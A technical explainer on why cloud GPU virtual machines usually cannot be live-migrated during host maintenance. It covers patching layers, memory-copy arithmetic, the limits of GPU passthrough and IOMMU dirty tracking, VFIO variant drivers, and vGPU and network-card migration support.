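# Live migration limits for GPU virtual machines during host maintenance

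## How cloud hosts are patched and what live migration does

Live migration moves a running virtual machine from one physical server to another with only a brief pause. Cloud providers use it to empty a server before they patch or repair it, and most customers don't notice. Live migration usually fails for a virtual machine that controls a physical GPU directly, which is how clouds usually rent out GPUs for AI work. Such a machine normally has to stop during maintenance.

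A *host* is a physical server on which a provider runs customers' virtual machines. The *hypervisor* is the host software that creates those machines and isolates them from each other and from the host. A *guest* is one virtual machine (VM), including its operating system. A guest appears to have its own processors, memory, disks and network card, but much of that hardware is software running on the host. On a typical Linux host, part of the hypervisor runs in the kernel, the core of the host's operating system, and the rest is an ordinary program that runs as a separate copy for each guest.

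A customer can patch the guest, but the provider has to patch everything beneath it. Those patches matter because the hypervisor separates customers who have no reason to trust each other. If someone finds a bug that lets a guest write outside its own memory, anyone who can rent a VM can try to attack the host or the other guests on it. AI customers often rent a guest that fills a whole host, so they may not share it with anyone, but the provider still has to protect its own network and the next customer to rent that host.

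Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* lists reasons besides security to work on a host, including failing memory and disks, work on a data centre's power supply, and resizing the disk partition that holds the host's operating system.

### What needs patching on an AI host

An AI server has more to patch than an ordinary one. It commonly holds eight GPUs, the switches that link them and several fast network cards, each with its own firmware (software stored on the component itself).

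| Layer | What it does | What a fix normally restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor program | Presents virtual devices to one guest | That process, and the guest with it unless the guest moves first |
| Host kernel, with its part of the hypervisor | Runs the host and enforces the separation between guests | Nothing, if a live patch will do; otherwise the kernel |
| Host-side GPU software | Manages the links between GPUs, or shares one GPU among guests | A process, a small VM or a driver |
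| CPU microcode | Controls how the processor carries out some instructions | The kernel |
| Mainboard BIOS | Starts the machine before the operating system loads | The whole machine |
| Management controller (BMC) | A small separate computer for running the host remotely | The controller alone |
| Network card firmware | Runs the card | The card and its driver, sometimes the whole machine |
| GPU firmware | Runs the GPU's internal controllers | Often the whole machine |

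Providers have made the most progress with the kernel. A live patch changes code in a running kernel by redirecting calls from a faulty function to a corrected one. This works well when a fix touches a few functions that can change one at a time. The Linux kernel documentation describes harder cases, such as a fix that changes the order in which several functions take locks, or the meaning of a data structure they share. In these cases, a thread, or the whole kernel, has to switch to all the new versions together, when nothing is using the old ones.

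Even so, Microsoft Azure engineers wrote around the end of 2019 that they used this method to deploy the vast majority of updates to the host operating system, and that they had also been able to patch the hypervisor this way since 2018. For most other updates, they paused the guests, kept their memory in place, updated the host and resumed the guests. Some variants of this second method did not work on a few specialised product lines, including the N series, Azure's GPU line.

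The host runs relatively little GPU software. In the example setup in NVIDIA's *Configuring Virtual Machines*, the host loads only a stub driver, a placeholder that keeps other host software from using the GPUs. The working driver runs inside the guest, and the customer is responsible for patching it. The remaining host software is mainly for the NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs to each other. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)*, the manual of a cloud-management system, describes a design that runs this software in a small service VM on each host and hides the switches from customers' guests. Updating the software should require only restarting the service VM, but a job using the links between GPUs might not survive the restart. Where a vendor's driver on the host shares one GPU among several guests, the provider normally has to take the guests off the GPU before replacing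 the driver.

Linux can update microcode while the system is running, which is called late loading, but Yu, Petkov and Raj explain in *The Linux Microcode Loader* why this is a bad idea. The two threads of a processor core share one microcode engine, so one thread may be halfway through an instruction while the other is replacing the microcode. The kernel can make all the processors wait in a loop during the update, but a few kinds of interrupt still get through. No one can certify that a given update is safe to load late, since it may remove a feature that running software depends on. Linux has left late loading off by default since version 5.19, and normally loads new microcode early in the next boot.

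Updates below the operating system require more disruptive restarts. For an eight-GPU server, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* says to reset only the management controller if nothing else has changed, but to power cycle the system after updating firmware in the BIOS, the PCIe switches (which connect devices to the processors) or the GPU tray. After a firmware update to the chip that checks whether other firmware is genuine, someone has to cut mains power to the whole server, either by unplugging every power supply or by using a remotely controlled power strip. Cisco requires the host to be off before a BIOS update on its dense GPU server. On AMD GPUs, administrators have to close all applications and should warn users before updating the firmware.

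Network cards vary in how much a firmware update disrupts them. The reset options in NVIDIA's firmware tools range from a live patch, which keeps the network link up, to a server reboot. In NVIDIA's sample output for one card, the live patch is unavailable and the default is to restart the driver and reset the card, which cuts off any guest relying on it.

So live patching handles much of the kernel maintenance but hardly any of the other host maintenance. Consistent with this, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Maintenance Help Page* says that Amazon does routine maintenance through live system updates and similar methods, but that some jobs, such as BIOS updates, may need a scheduled stop or reboot.

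A provider also cannot restart everything at once. NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates*, a manual for fleet-management software called NICo, describes a scheduler that by default runs every five minutes, counts the hosts out of service and starts more updates only up to a cap. The sample configuration sets the cap at five machines or ten percent of the site, whichever is lower, and permits automatic reboots only within a four-hour window. Some hardware needs more than a reboot. A manual service procedure for the GB200, a rack-scale NVIDIA system, can cover switches, management controllers, GPUs and network cards, include a secure erase of the storage drives, and end with a power cycle and a health check.

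### An ordinary live migration, step by step

These restarts don't disrupt any users if the host has no virtual machines running on it. Live migration moves the virtual machines off the host beforehand, and Google has published a fairly complete account of how this works.

A new BIOS version, planned hardware work or a signal that a component is about to fail can trigger a migration. Google's cluster software schedules the move under policies that include a limit on how many of one customer's VMs may migrate at once. It notifies the guest, waits, picks a target host and sets up an empty VM there. The source and target hosts authenticate to each other, and the migration then proceeds in three stages.

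1. **Source brownout.** The guest keeps running on the old host while the hypervisor copies its memory to the new one. The guest is also changing its memory all this time, so the hypervisor keeps track of the changed pages (small fixed-size blocks of memory) and sends those again.
2. **Blackout.** When further copying brings diminishing returns, the hypervisor pauses the guest and sends whatever is left. For this moment the guest is not running anywhere.
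3. **Target brownout.** The guest runs on the new host. The old one still helps out, for instance by forwarding network packets until the data centre's network has caught up with the guest's new location. After that the system deletes the old copy.

A simple model shows why the blackout can be so short. Suppose the guest has M gigabytes of memory, the link copies B gigabytes per second, and the guest changes D gigabytes per second. The first pass takes M/B seconds. During that time the guest changes D × M/B gigabytes, which the second pass has to send. After n passes, M × (D/B)^n gigabytes remain.

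If a guest has 64 GB of memory and changes 0.2 GB of it per second, the first pass over a 2 GB per second link takes 32 seconds and leaves 6.4 GB to resend (illustrative figures, not Google's). After the third pass only 64 MB remain, and the guest pauses for 32 milliseconds while they are copied. If the same guest changed 1.8 GB per second, three passes would still leave about 47 GB, and a pause at that point would last 23 seconds. Real guests tend to rewrite the same pages, which leaves less to resend than this model suggests. The method requires the hypervisor to track which pages have changed.

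Google says the pause is typically much less than a second. The guest does not reboot, and it keeps its IP addresses, disks and application state. Its clock may appear to jump forward by up to five seconds. Programs that watch for the advance notice can prepare for the migration, and demanding programs may run slower during the brownouts. Van Woudenberg (2016), in *Lessons learned from a year of using live migration in production*, reported that the vast majority of Google's customers had not noticed its maintenance, apart from a handful whose applications handled migration badly. At that time, Google also planned to stop upgrading its virtualization software in place and migrate the guests instead, partly so that it would have only one mechanism to improve. Azure favored other methods. In the 2019 account, live migration comes last of four methods, after patching in place, and its pause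 is usually five seconds or less.

Unlike patching in place, migration works whichever layer needs the fix. Once the guests have moved to other hosts, the provider can replace the kernel, flash the BIOS or power off the machine. Google uses migration for host operating system and BIOS updates, security patches, network and power work, and hardware that is failing but has not yet failed. Migration cannot handle a sudden, complete failure, in which case the guest stops and restarts on another host.

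Live migration takes up capacity. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's scheduler handles this by patching hosts that are already empty, steering new VMs towards them, and live-migrating guests off the others. The total time for a move grows with the guest's memory and local storage. In their simulations, the team conservatively assumed that each move occupies both hosts for 20 minutes.

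Waiting for VMs to finish on their own would take less effort, but most of the work on the hosts at any given moment will not finish soon. In the same data, although 88% of VMs lived for less than an hour, those that lived longer accounted for 98% of the processor time.

### Why AI guests are different

The hypervisor normally mediates a guest's access to physical devices. *GPU passthrough* bypasses the hypervisor and gives one guest direct control of a physical GPU. According to Google Cloud's *About GPU instances*, Google uses passthrough to provide GPUs for most workloads. Google Cloud rents its A4X Max machines only as bare metal, with no hypervisor layer of its own, and it does not live-migrate bare metal either.

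Passthrough is attractive because it is fast. A training job constantly sends commands to its GPUs and moves large amounts of data between the GPUs, the host's memory and the network, so going through the hypervisor at each step would slow it down. Passthrough also lets the guest run the vendor's ordinary driver and use all of the GPU's features.

Much of that data travels by *direct memory access* (DMA), in which a device reads and writes the machine's memory without going through the CPU. The program on the CPU sets up a transfer, then does other work while the GPU fetches the data.

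Without limits on DMA, a guest in control of a GPU could direct it to read the host's memory or another guest's. The *IOMMU*, a hardware unit, prevents this by translating the memory addresses a device uses and limiting which memory the device can reach. The provider configures it so that a passed-through GPU can reach only its own guest's memory. The hypervisor then does not have to intervene while the GPU works.

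With GPU passthrough, the hypervisor does not handle the guest's access to the GPU, so it cannot track what it would have to copy during a live migration. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules out live migration in this setup. Google stops its GPU virtual machines for host maintenance and restarts them afterwards if the customer wishes.

A provider can fix any layer in the table whenever it chooses on a host full of ordinary guests, but on a host with passed-through GPUs, a fix that requires restarting the kernel or the machine will usually interrupt somebody's work. Providers limit such interruptions. According to Google Cloud's *Manage host events across compute instances*, planned interruptions on most of Google's large GPU machines typically come at least 90 days apart. Under Oracle's *GPU Memory Fabric Firmware Pinning*, a firmware upgrade on a group of linked GPU hosts cannot begin until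 the customer has shut down every cluster running there. A serious flaw may become public between these interruptions. What happens to security patching when the provider cannot first move the guests to another host?

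## Why a passed-through GPU cannot simply be copied

To live-migrate a guest with a passed-through GPU, a provider would have to copy the guest's ordinary memory and all the state inside the GPU, then resume both on another host exactly as they were when they stopped. The hypervisor can migrate an ordinary guest by itself, but with a passed-through GPU it cannot read some of the state it has to copy, and by default it cannot tell which memory the GPU has changed since the last copying pass.

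### State inside the GPU

The hypervisor program stores the state of an ordinary guest's virtual devices in variables, which it can copy with the rest of the VM. A physical device keeps its state in its own circuits. *Journey of advancing device migration for virtio PCI hardware devices*, by Pandit, Burla and colleagues, points out that this state is not part of the VM's memory. The device therefore needs a way for the hypervisor to read the state on the old host and set it on the new one. The paper deals with network cards, whose state is mostly queue addresses, filter tables and similar settings.

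A GPU's state includes its on-board memory, queues of commands, page tables for finding data, controllers running their own firmware, and thousands of threads that may be halfway through a calculation. Host software can reach some of this, because data-centre GPUs usually expose their control registers, and often their memory, at addresses that the host's processors can read. But copying those would not let another GPU continue the work. Vendors do not document many of the registers, some of the state never appears outside the chip, and writing an old value back to a register may trigger an action instead of restoring anything. *gMig*, a paper by Lu, Zheng and colleagues on migrating shared GPUs, says that passthrough is poorly suited to migration because the hypervisor cannot see some of the hardware's state.

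Software that works through the GPU's driver can avoid most of these problems. *CRIUgpu* (2025) extends CRIU, a common Linux tool for saving and restoring running programs, to programs that use NVIDIA or AMD GPUs. It uses functions in the vendors' drivers to save and restore the GPU's state. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *PARALLELGPUOS*. The tool stops sending work to the GPU, waits for it to finish what it has already started, and then copies out the GPU's memory along with a record of the queues and any work not yet sent. Because of the wait, the tool doesn't have to save half-finished calculations. On the destination machine, the driver sets up a fresh GPU, and the tool copies the memory back and sends the waiting work.

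Even then, the program may hold GPU memory addresses and reference numbers for things like queues, which a fresh GPU would assign differently. *Singularity* (2022), a paper on Microsoft's scheduler for AI jobs, solves this with a proxy between the program and the GPU. The proxy takes nearly all of the GPU's memory at startup so it can always place data at the same addresses. It also gives the program substitute reference numbers, which it can later match to new real ones.

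A provider renting out passed-through GPUs cannot call the driver's checkpoint functions or insert a proxy without the customer's cooperation, because the driver runs inside the guest, which the customer controls. The hypervisor can copy the GPU's complete state from outside the guest only if the vendor supplies a way to export it.

Guests with several GPUs also pose a timing problem, because the GPUs may write directly into each other's memory and the hypervisor cannot stop them all at the same instant. QEMU's *VFIO device migration* describes a solution. (QEMU is the hypervisor program on many Linux hosts, and VFIO is the Linux interface for handing a physical device to a guest.) Each device first enters an intermediate state, in which it finishes its outstanding transfers to other devices and still accepts incoming ones but starts no new ones. Once all the devices are in this state, QEMU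 can stop them one by one. QEMU blocks migration of a guest with several passed-through devices unless they all support this state.

### Changes that bypass the CPU

Repeated copying depends on a record of which pages have changed, or become "dirty", since the hypervisor last sent them. For an ordinary guest, the CPU produces this record as it translates addresses. When the guest writes to a page, the CPU looks up the page in tables that the hypervisor controls and sets a dirty flag there. *Out of Hypervisor (OoH)* (Bitchebe and Tchana, 2022) explains how Intel's processors speed this up. Whenever a write sets a dirty flag, the processor also adds the page's address to a 512-address buffer. When the buffer fills, the processor passes control to the hypervisor, which moves the addresses to a longer list.

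A GPU's DMA writes go through the IOMMU, which has page tables separate from the CPU's, as the Linux kernel documentation describes. So the GPU can change a page in the guest's memory without setting the CPU's dirty flag for that page. If the hypervisor relied on the CPU's record alone, it would start the guest on the new host with an old copy of that page, and a training job could continue on corrupted data with no visible error.

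If nothing tracks the device's writes, QEMU plays it safe by treating every page the device can reach as "perpetually marked dirty", according to its documentation. Each round of copying then sends all those pages again, so copying them before the pause doesn't make the pause shorter. The servers in Huang and colleagues' experiments had 1 TB of ordinary memory each. A guest using all of it would have to stop for about 20 seconds while the data crossed a 400 gigabit per second link (50 GB per second), not counting the time to copy any GPU memory.

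A device can log its own DMA writes if it has that feature. Otherwise, the IOMMU can track writes from any device behind it, including a GPU. *IOMMUFD Dirty Tracking* (Martins, 2023) presents the Linux code for IOMMU tracking. Newer IOMMUs set a dirty bit in their own page tables when a device writes to a page. The kernel reads these bits into a bitmap that covers the guest's memory, then clears them so that it can detect the next write. The hypervisor combines this bitmap with the record of CPU writes and resends any page that appears in either.

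According to Martins, the hardware feature exists in AMD server processors from the Milan generation onwards and in newer versions of Intel's and Arm's IOMMUs. The 2023 code covered only AMD and Intel, and is included in Linux 6.7, as Martins (2024) noted when submitting the matching changes to QEMU. QEMU has checked for the feature and requested it since July 2024, according to a copy of its source history kept by OpenBMC. QEMU's documentation, which still describes IOMMU tracking as unavailable, is out of date.

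Pandit and colleagues tried IOMMU tracking on an AMD Genoa server with passed-through network cards and found that it had no effect on the total migration time or the pause. Genoa and Intel's Sapphire Rapids both support it, but they warn that slightly older processors, still common in clouds, do not. Many GPU servers have these older processors, including the ones Huang and colleagues used, which each have eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs and Intel processors from the generation before Sapphire Rapids.

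Tracking a GPU's writes to guest memory does not slow them. Williamson (2024), in *Unleashing VFIO's Potential*, notes that a device on a full-width PCIe 6.0 connection could change the guest's memory at 128 GB per second, more than twice the speed of a 400 gigabit link. In practice, a GPU probably reuses the same transfer buffers much of the time, which leaves fewer pages to resend.

A bigger limitation is that the IOMMU handles only traffic between devices and host memory. When a GPU writes to its own memory, the data never leaves the card. Huang and colleagues, who worked with A100s, report that the GPU has separate page tables for that memory and that these have no dirty bits. IOMMU tracking therefore gives the hypervisor a list of changes to host memory, but not to GPU memory.

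### Pinned memory

For guests that change their memory too fast, hypervisors can also use *post-copy* migration, which starts the guest on the new host first and sends most of its memory afterwards. If the guest needs a page that has not arrived, the CPU raises a fault, QEMU requests the page from the old host, and the guest's thread waits for it (QEMU, *Postcopy*). Post-copy caps the time and traffic a migration can take, but it splits the guest's memory between two hosts during the migration, and if either host fails, the guest is lost. *Seamless Transitions* (Attar-Khorasani, Sherpa and colleagues, 2025), a review of migration methods, reports that almost no real system uses post-copy, because of this lower reliability.

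GPU passthrough normally rules out post-copy migration, in which the VM starts running on the new host before all its memory has arrived. The IOMMU's tables give the physical location of every page the GPU can reach, and the guest may direct the GPU to any of those pages at any time. The host therefore has to *pin* them, keeping them at fixed places in physical memory and never swapping them to disk. If a page is still on the old host, the GPU on the new host cannot find its contents. A CPU can pause until a missing page arrives, but a typical device cannot, so its transfer fails. QEMU does not support post-copy for VFIO devices. Its documentation does not explain why, but pinning would be a sufficient reason.

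This could change, because PCI, the standard for connecting devices, has an optional mechanism that lets a device request a missing page. Williamson also lists page faults among the features that IOMMUFD, the newer Linux interface for managing IOMMUs, should support. Fetching missing pages on demand might still be slow. QEMU's developers warn that with 1 GB pages and a 10 gigabit link, a CPU thread may wait about a second for one missing page. On a GPU, thousands of threads might need that page.

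### An identical GPU on the new host

Google's GPU virtual machines cannot live-migrate "because they are assigned to specific hardware devices," according to Google documentation quoted in *GPU instances failing to be created* (Rahman, 2017), a thread started by a customer who got an error about live migration when trying to rent a single GPU. This is only part of the explanation, since Google has many GPUs of each model and a second one would work if it matched the first closely enough.

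The new GPU has to be the same model as the old one, with the same amount of memory, and its firmware has to work with the driver already running in the guest. The driver reads the GPU's model, memory size and features when it loads, and programs then pick or compile code for that model. None of this software restarts after a live migration. The new GPU also has to be able to load the saved state. In Pandit and colleagues' design for network cards, the old host can send a list of the card's fixed properties, and the new host checks that they match its own card exactly.

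The firmware requirement can be a problem when a firmware update is the reason for the move. If the new host already has the new version, the vendor has to make sure that version can load state saved under the old one.

An ordinary guest can move to any compatible host with enough free processors and memory. A guest with eight GPUs usually needs an empty host of the same type, with its GPUs connected in the same way. A provider that wanted to migrate such guests would have to keep some of these expensive machines idle.

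### How long the copying takes

In the simple model from the previous section, M × (D/B)^n gigabytes remain after n rounds of copying, where M is the guest's memory, B the speed of the link and D the rate at which the guest changes memory. The remainder shrinks only if D is smaller than B. Each round lasts as long as the link needs to send what the round before left over, so if the hypervisor pauses the guest after N rounds, adding up their times gives:

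- Copying time before the pause = (M/B) × (1 − (D/B)^N) / (1 − D/B)
- Blackout = (M/B) × (D/B)^N + S

S is the time for everything else that happens during the pause, such as stopping the devices and loading their state on the new host. With more rounds, the copying time approaches M/(B − D), because the migration can use only the link speed left after keeping up with the guest's changes.

Take a host with eight GPUs of 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, and a single 400 gigabit link. Suppose for now that the hypervisor can read the GPUs' memory and knows what has changed, and that it pauses the guest once it can send the rest in half a second. Leaving out S, the results are:

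| Rate of change D | Rounds before the pause | Copying time before the pause | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GB/s | 2 | 14 s | 0.13 s |
| 25 GB/s | 5 | 25 s | 0.4 s |
| 45 GB/s | 31 | 123 s | 0.49 s |
| 50 GB/s or more | Never gets there | No limit | 12.8 s |

The last row is the same as stopping the GPUs at the start and copying everything once.

The GPUs' memory bandwidth limits which rows are realistic. An 80 GB A100 can read and write its own memory at about 2 TB per second, so eight together reach about 16 TB per second, more than 300 times the speed of the link. D will be well below this, because much of that traffic is reading and many of the writes go to the same places repeatedly. Even so, D only has to exceed 50 GB per second, or about 6 GB per second for each GPU, and the copying will never catch up.

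How much copying in rounds shortens the blackout depends on what the GPUs are doing. *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005), which introduced this method for VMs and achieved pauses as short as 60 milliseconds, observed that a guest rewrites some pages so often that there is no point in sending them early. It called these pages the writable working set. In a training job, this set can include most of the GPU's memory. Each training step normally updates all the model's weights, along with the running averages used to calculate the updates, and overwrites the intermediate results of the previous step. If a step is shorter than a round of copying, almost all of this memory is dirty again by the end of the round. If W is the amount of dirty memory, the blackout will be at least W/B however many rounds the hypervisor does. For a job that fills its GPUs, that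 is close to the full 12.8 seconds.

Inference, or running a finished model, is easier because the weights stay the same and the GPU mainly changes its working data. Huang and colleagues compared the contents of GPU memory with those of host memory. For a job running Meta's Llama 2 model, all but about 1 GB of a 48 GB GPU image exactly duplicated data in host memory, which still held the weights as the program had loaded them. For a job training the much smaller GPT-2 model, none of the 28.7 GB image was duplicated in host memory, because training had changed the weights on the GPU.

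GPUs sold in 2026 have much more memory. NVIDIA's B300 and AMD's MI355X each have 288 GB and can read and write it at about 8 TB per second.

| | Eight GPUs of 80 GB (A100) | Eight GPUs of 288 GB (B300 or MI355X) |
|---|---|---|
| Total GPU memory | 640 GB | 2,304 GB |
| Combined memory bandwidth | About 16 TB/s | About 64 TB/s |
| Time to copy over one 400 Gb/s link | 12.8 s | 46 s |
| Time to copy over one 800 Gb/s link | 6.4 s | 23 s |
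| Time to copy over eight 800 Gb/s links | 0.8 s | 2.9 s |

Networks have also become faster, but not by enough. Together, eight of the newer GPUs can change their memory up to 640 times as fast as one 800 Gb/s link can copy it, a worse ratio than for the A100s on a link half as fast. Large AI servers often have a fast network card for every GPU, which would cut the copying time to a few seconds. But the guest usually controls those cards too and is using them for its job.

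A common remedy, called auto-converge, is to slow the guest's CPUs until the copying catches up. This would work less directly with a GPU, which continues at full speed through the work already in its queue.

Real pauses are also longer than M/B, because S can be large. When Huang and colleagues moved a Llama 2 inference job by stopping it and copying everything, they had to send about 50 GB of GPU memory over a 200 gigabit link. That should take 2 seconds, but the service was down for 7.9 seconds. One reason is that the new GPU has to be set up before it can do any work. Across their tests, this setup took 50–83% of the time spent restoring a job.

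*QEMU live migration device state transfer parallelization via multifd channels* (Szmigiero, 2024) reports a similar gap with network cards. Four virtual functions (parts of a card that a guest can control as if they were separate cards) had about 430 MiB of state between them. A 100 gigabit link could carry that in less than 0.04 seconds, yet the guest was down for 1.8 seconds, or 1.1 when QEMU handled the four in parallel. Szmigiero expects GPUs to have the same problem, since they probably have at least as much onboard memory.

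### Limits of principle and missing support

Most of these obstacles come from what current GPUs and drivers support. Lu and colleagues live-migrated guests that used Intel's integrated graphics, with average pauses of 119 milliseconds on Linux and 302 milliseconds on Windows. Their hypervisor lets ordinary commands run directly on the GPU but intercepts changes to its registers and page tables, so it can rebuild them on the new host. These GPUs also lack dirty bits, so the team calculated a hash, a short fingerprint, of each page and resent only the pages whose hash had changed. That cut the number of pages sent during the pause by up to 80%.

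Integrated graphics are an easier case than the GPUs in an AI server because they use a small part of the host's main memory, which the hypervisor can read directly. Hashing a separate GPU's memory on the host's processors would require moving all the data off the card first. The GPU could do the hashing itself quickly. Huang and colleagues calculated checksums for 50.6 GB on an A100 in 155 milliseconds. But this would mean running code on a GPU that the guest controls.

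Engineers have also found ways to record memory changes as they happen. *Targeted page migration for guest virtual machine* (2022), a US patent, describes a GPU that identifies which pages a guest has modified, so that only those pages have to move. In *Live Migration of Virtual Machines from/to Host Computers with Graphics Virtualization* (2017), a European patent application, the hypervisor reads the commands going to the GPU and works out which host memory they will change. Neither document shows that anyone sells such a product, but they suggest that missing dirty bits are a design choice.

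It may even be possible to get around the convergence problem for training. PARALLELGPUOS, Huang and colleagues' system, intercepts a program's calls to the GPU driver and infers from them which blocks of GPU memory each piece of work will change. If too much memory is changing, it stops sending work to the GPU and records the program's further requests. It then copies the remaining changes and sends the recorded requests, rather than their results, to the new GPU to carry out. For the Llama 2 job, whose memory already changes slowly, the system reduced the pause from 7.9 seconds to 0.4. But it supports only programs that use a single GPU, and it has to run alongside the program, where a provider of passed-through GPUs has no access.

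Even with better support, migration would need a spare host, and the network would still be slower than the GPUs' memory. But a provider may not need a very short pause. Attar-Khorasani and colleagues argue that the longest pause that still counts as live migration depends on the application, and that stopping and copying is sometimes good enough. Many training jobs could probably tolerate a pause of 13 or even 46 seconds, as long as their network connections survived it, and would lose less time than in a reboot. The arithmetic rules out a sub-second pause for most large training jobs, but not migration itself. The more basic obstacle is that the hypervisor cannot save and restore the GPU's internal state, and only the GPU's vendor is in a good position to change that.

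## Which GPUs and network cards can be migrated, and why clusters still are not

Vendors already provide a way to export the state of some devices. NVIDIA supports live migration for guests that use its GPUs through its vGPU software, and guests that use its recent network cards can also be migrated. Live migration is still unavailable for some GPU products and for GPU passthrough as clouds usually offer it. Training clusters are harder to migrate because pausing one guest holds up all the others.

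### The VFIO migration interface

The general-purpose VFIO driver in Linux can give a guest almost any PCI device, but it cannot save the device's state. That requires a *variant driver*, a VFIO driver for one family of devices that can also stop the device, export its state and load that state into another device of the same kind. Someone who knows the device, usually its vendor, has to write this driver. The hypervisor does not need to understand the state. In the version of the interface that Gunthorpe, a kernel developer, wrote in 2022, the hypervisor reads the state as a stream of bytes and passes it to the driver on the new host.

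QEMU goes through these steps for a device that supports every part of the interface:

1. **Setup.** The old host prepares to save the device's state. The new host puts its own device into a "resuming" state, in which the device accepts saved state but does no work.
2. **Pre-copy.** The device keeps working while its driver sends a first copy of its state.
3. **Quiet period.** QEMU pauses the guest's processors and stops the device from starting transfers to other devices.
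4. **Stop and copy.** The device stops completely, and the driver sends whatever remains.
5. **Resume.** Once the new device has loaded everything, it starts accepting transfers from other devices. Then it starts its own work, and the guest continues.

If the migration fails, QEMU sets the old device running again, so the guest should lose only a little time.

Pre-copy is optional because it requires more of the device. According to the commit that added pre-copy to the Linux kernel's *vfio* code, the device tracks changes to its internal state so that there is less to send after the device stops. A GPU would have to track changes to its own memory, which the A100 cannot do with its page tables.

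Pre-copy can also save time when the state is small. NVIDIA's network cards first send a short description of the resources that the new card will need, which can take a long time to set up. QEMU can wait for this setup to finish before it pauses the guest. A GPU driver could use the same feature to prepare the new GPU in advance. That might help a lot, because GPU setup took more than half of the restore time in Huang and colleagues' tests.

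Not every variant driver supports migration. NVIDIA wrote the Linux variant driver for its Grace Hopper GPUs, for example, to give guests access to the GPU's memory, not to support migration. Cloud software therefore needs a record of which devices can be migrated. *Live migrate VFIO devices using kernel variant drivers*, a specification for the widely used open-source cloud system OpenStack, has operators label each device as migratable or not and lets them offer separate VM types for the two.

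### Migrating guests with GPUs

NVIDIA's *Live Migration* lists three platforms where vGPU guests can migrate: Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Ubuntu, both using KVM (the hypervisor built into Linux), and VMware vSphere. A vGPU guest still sends most of its work straight to the GPU, but NVIDIA's software on the host creates the virtual GPU and manages its memory, so it can stop the virtual GPU and save its state. With passthrough, the host normally has no such software. An H100 may therefore be able to migrate in a company's own data centre that uses vGPU, but not in a public cloud that uses passthrough.

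The two hosts have to match closely. NVIDIA does not support migration between H100, H200 and H800 boards, or between the 80 GB PCIe and 94 GB NVL versions of a board. Only some of the GPUs that support vGPU also support migration, according to *VxRail*, a Dell support article for its VMware servers. NVIDIA has also disabled vGPU migration for guests that use certain features of its CUDA programming platform, including unified memory, which lets programs use the same addresses on the CPU and the GPU.

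A VM usually can't move to a host whose vGPU software is older than the software on its current host. In NVIDIA's *Suspend and resume between hosts running different versions of the vGPU manager*, a VM suspended under release 20.0 fails to resume under release 19.4. Live migration has to load the same kind of saved state, so it probably has the same limit. This does not stop a provider from moving VMs to hosts with newer software, which is what patching requires. But if the new release has a serious fault, the provider may not be able to move them back.

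A VM with a vGPU pauses during live migration, and VMware warns that users cannot reach it during this "stun time". NVIDIA describes these moves as happening "without guest downtime" and gives no pause times. In two releases of vSphere 6.7, from 2018 and 2019, a migration could fail if the pause exceeded 100 seconds and the vGPU had 24 GB of memory or more. VMware fixed the timeout in the next update. Sending 24 GB in 100 seconds requires only about 2 gigabits per second, so the network probably did not cause such long pauses. In the vSphere 8.0 documentation, VMware still tells administrators to turn on vGPU migration with an advanced setting.

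A vGPU can take up a whole GPU, so a provider could rent out entire GPUs this way and still migrate the VMs. NVIDIA does not say whether its migration support covers a VM with all eight GPUs of a server. Public clouds mostly use passthrough instead, although it also has some overhead. In tests reported in *MaLV-OS* (2025), a paper on operating systems for machine learning in VMs, training on one to eight GPUs took 13% longer on average in a VM with passthrough than directly on the server.

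Windows Server 2025 can divide a GPU among guests through GPU partitioning (GPU-P). Microsoft supports live migration for these guests, but it doesn't always work. In *GPU-P Live Migration fails in Hyper-V 2025 cluster with NVIDIA A16 cards*, a May 2026 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an administrator found that migrations aborted immediately. Each guest had only an eighth of a GPU, with less than 2 GB of memory, so the amount of data was not the problem. The host showed support for incoming migrations, but the guest's partition showed no support for outgoing ones. The thread offers no solution. Attar-Khorasani and colleagues also mention reports of difficulties with GPU-P, but a few reports don't show how often it fails.

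NVIDIA (2026) lists as a known issue that its management tool shows vGPU migration as supported on every hypervisor, including those that cannot do it. So the only reliable check is to test a migration on the exact combination of GPU, driver and hypervisor.

Intel's newer GPUs use SR-IOV to split into virtual functions, and Linux has included Intel's VFIO variant driver for them since version 6.19 in early 2026. Lu and colleagues measured short pauses on older Intel graphics, but with a different migration method, so their results are a poor guide to the new driver's speed. AMD's Instinct GPUs for AI servers also support SR-IOV, but that doesn't show whether they can migrate, because SR-IOV specifies how to divide a device but not how to save the state of each part.

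### Migrating guests with network cards

Live migration is more advanced for network cards than for GPUs because the cards have much less state. In many runs on an idle guest, Szmigiero's shortest pauses were 274 milliseconds with one virtual function of an NVIDIA ConnectX-7 card and 434 milliseconds with two. Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, report pauses of 128 to 334 milliseconds with NVIDIA's BlueField-3 cards. The pause stayed in that range as the number of queues rose from 1 to 128 because the cards sent much of their state before the pause.

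NVIDIA's *SR-IOV Live Migration* limits live migration to network cards in Ethernet mode, which rules out the many AI clusters that use InfiniBand networks instead. A ConnectX-7 card can migrate at most four virtual functions at the same time. The cards on both hosts must be identical and have the same firmware version.

The firmware rule can prevent a provider from using migration to install new firmware on the cards. Suppose every card in a data centre has version 1, and version 2 fixes a security flaw. The provider can move the guests off one host and update its card, but guests on the other hosts can then move only to hosts that still have version 1, and the provider eventually runs out of those. The last guests have to stop, or the provider has to wait for customers to shut them down. Migration would still help with kernel or BIOS updates that leave the card's firmware unchanged.

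Migration can fail even when the firmware versions match. In a Red Hat bug report, a tester described being unable to migrate a VM with an NVIDIA network card on a Grace Hopper machine. Mismatched firmware had caused the same error in an earlier release, but this time the versions matched.

### Saving the program instead of the VM

Another option is to save only the program that is using the GPU. Attar-Khorasani and colleagues describe how CRIU does this for ordinary Linux programs. CRIU freezes the program, collects information about it from the kernel, and temporarily inserts a small piece of code that writes out the program's memory. It can also send the memory to another machine without saving it to disk first.

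CRIU cannot capture what is on the GPU by itself, so CRIUgpu uses the vendor's driver to do it. With NVIDIA's CUDA checkpointing, the driver copies the GPU's memory into the host's memory and releases the GPU. CRIU can then save the program like any other.

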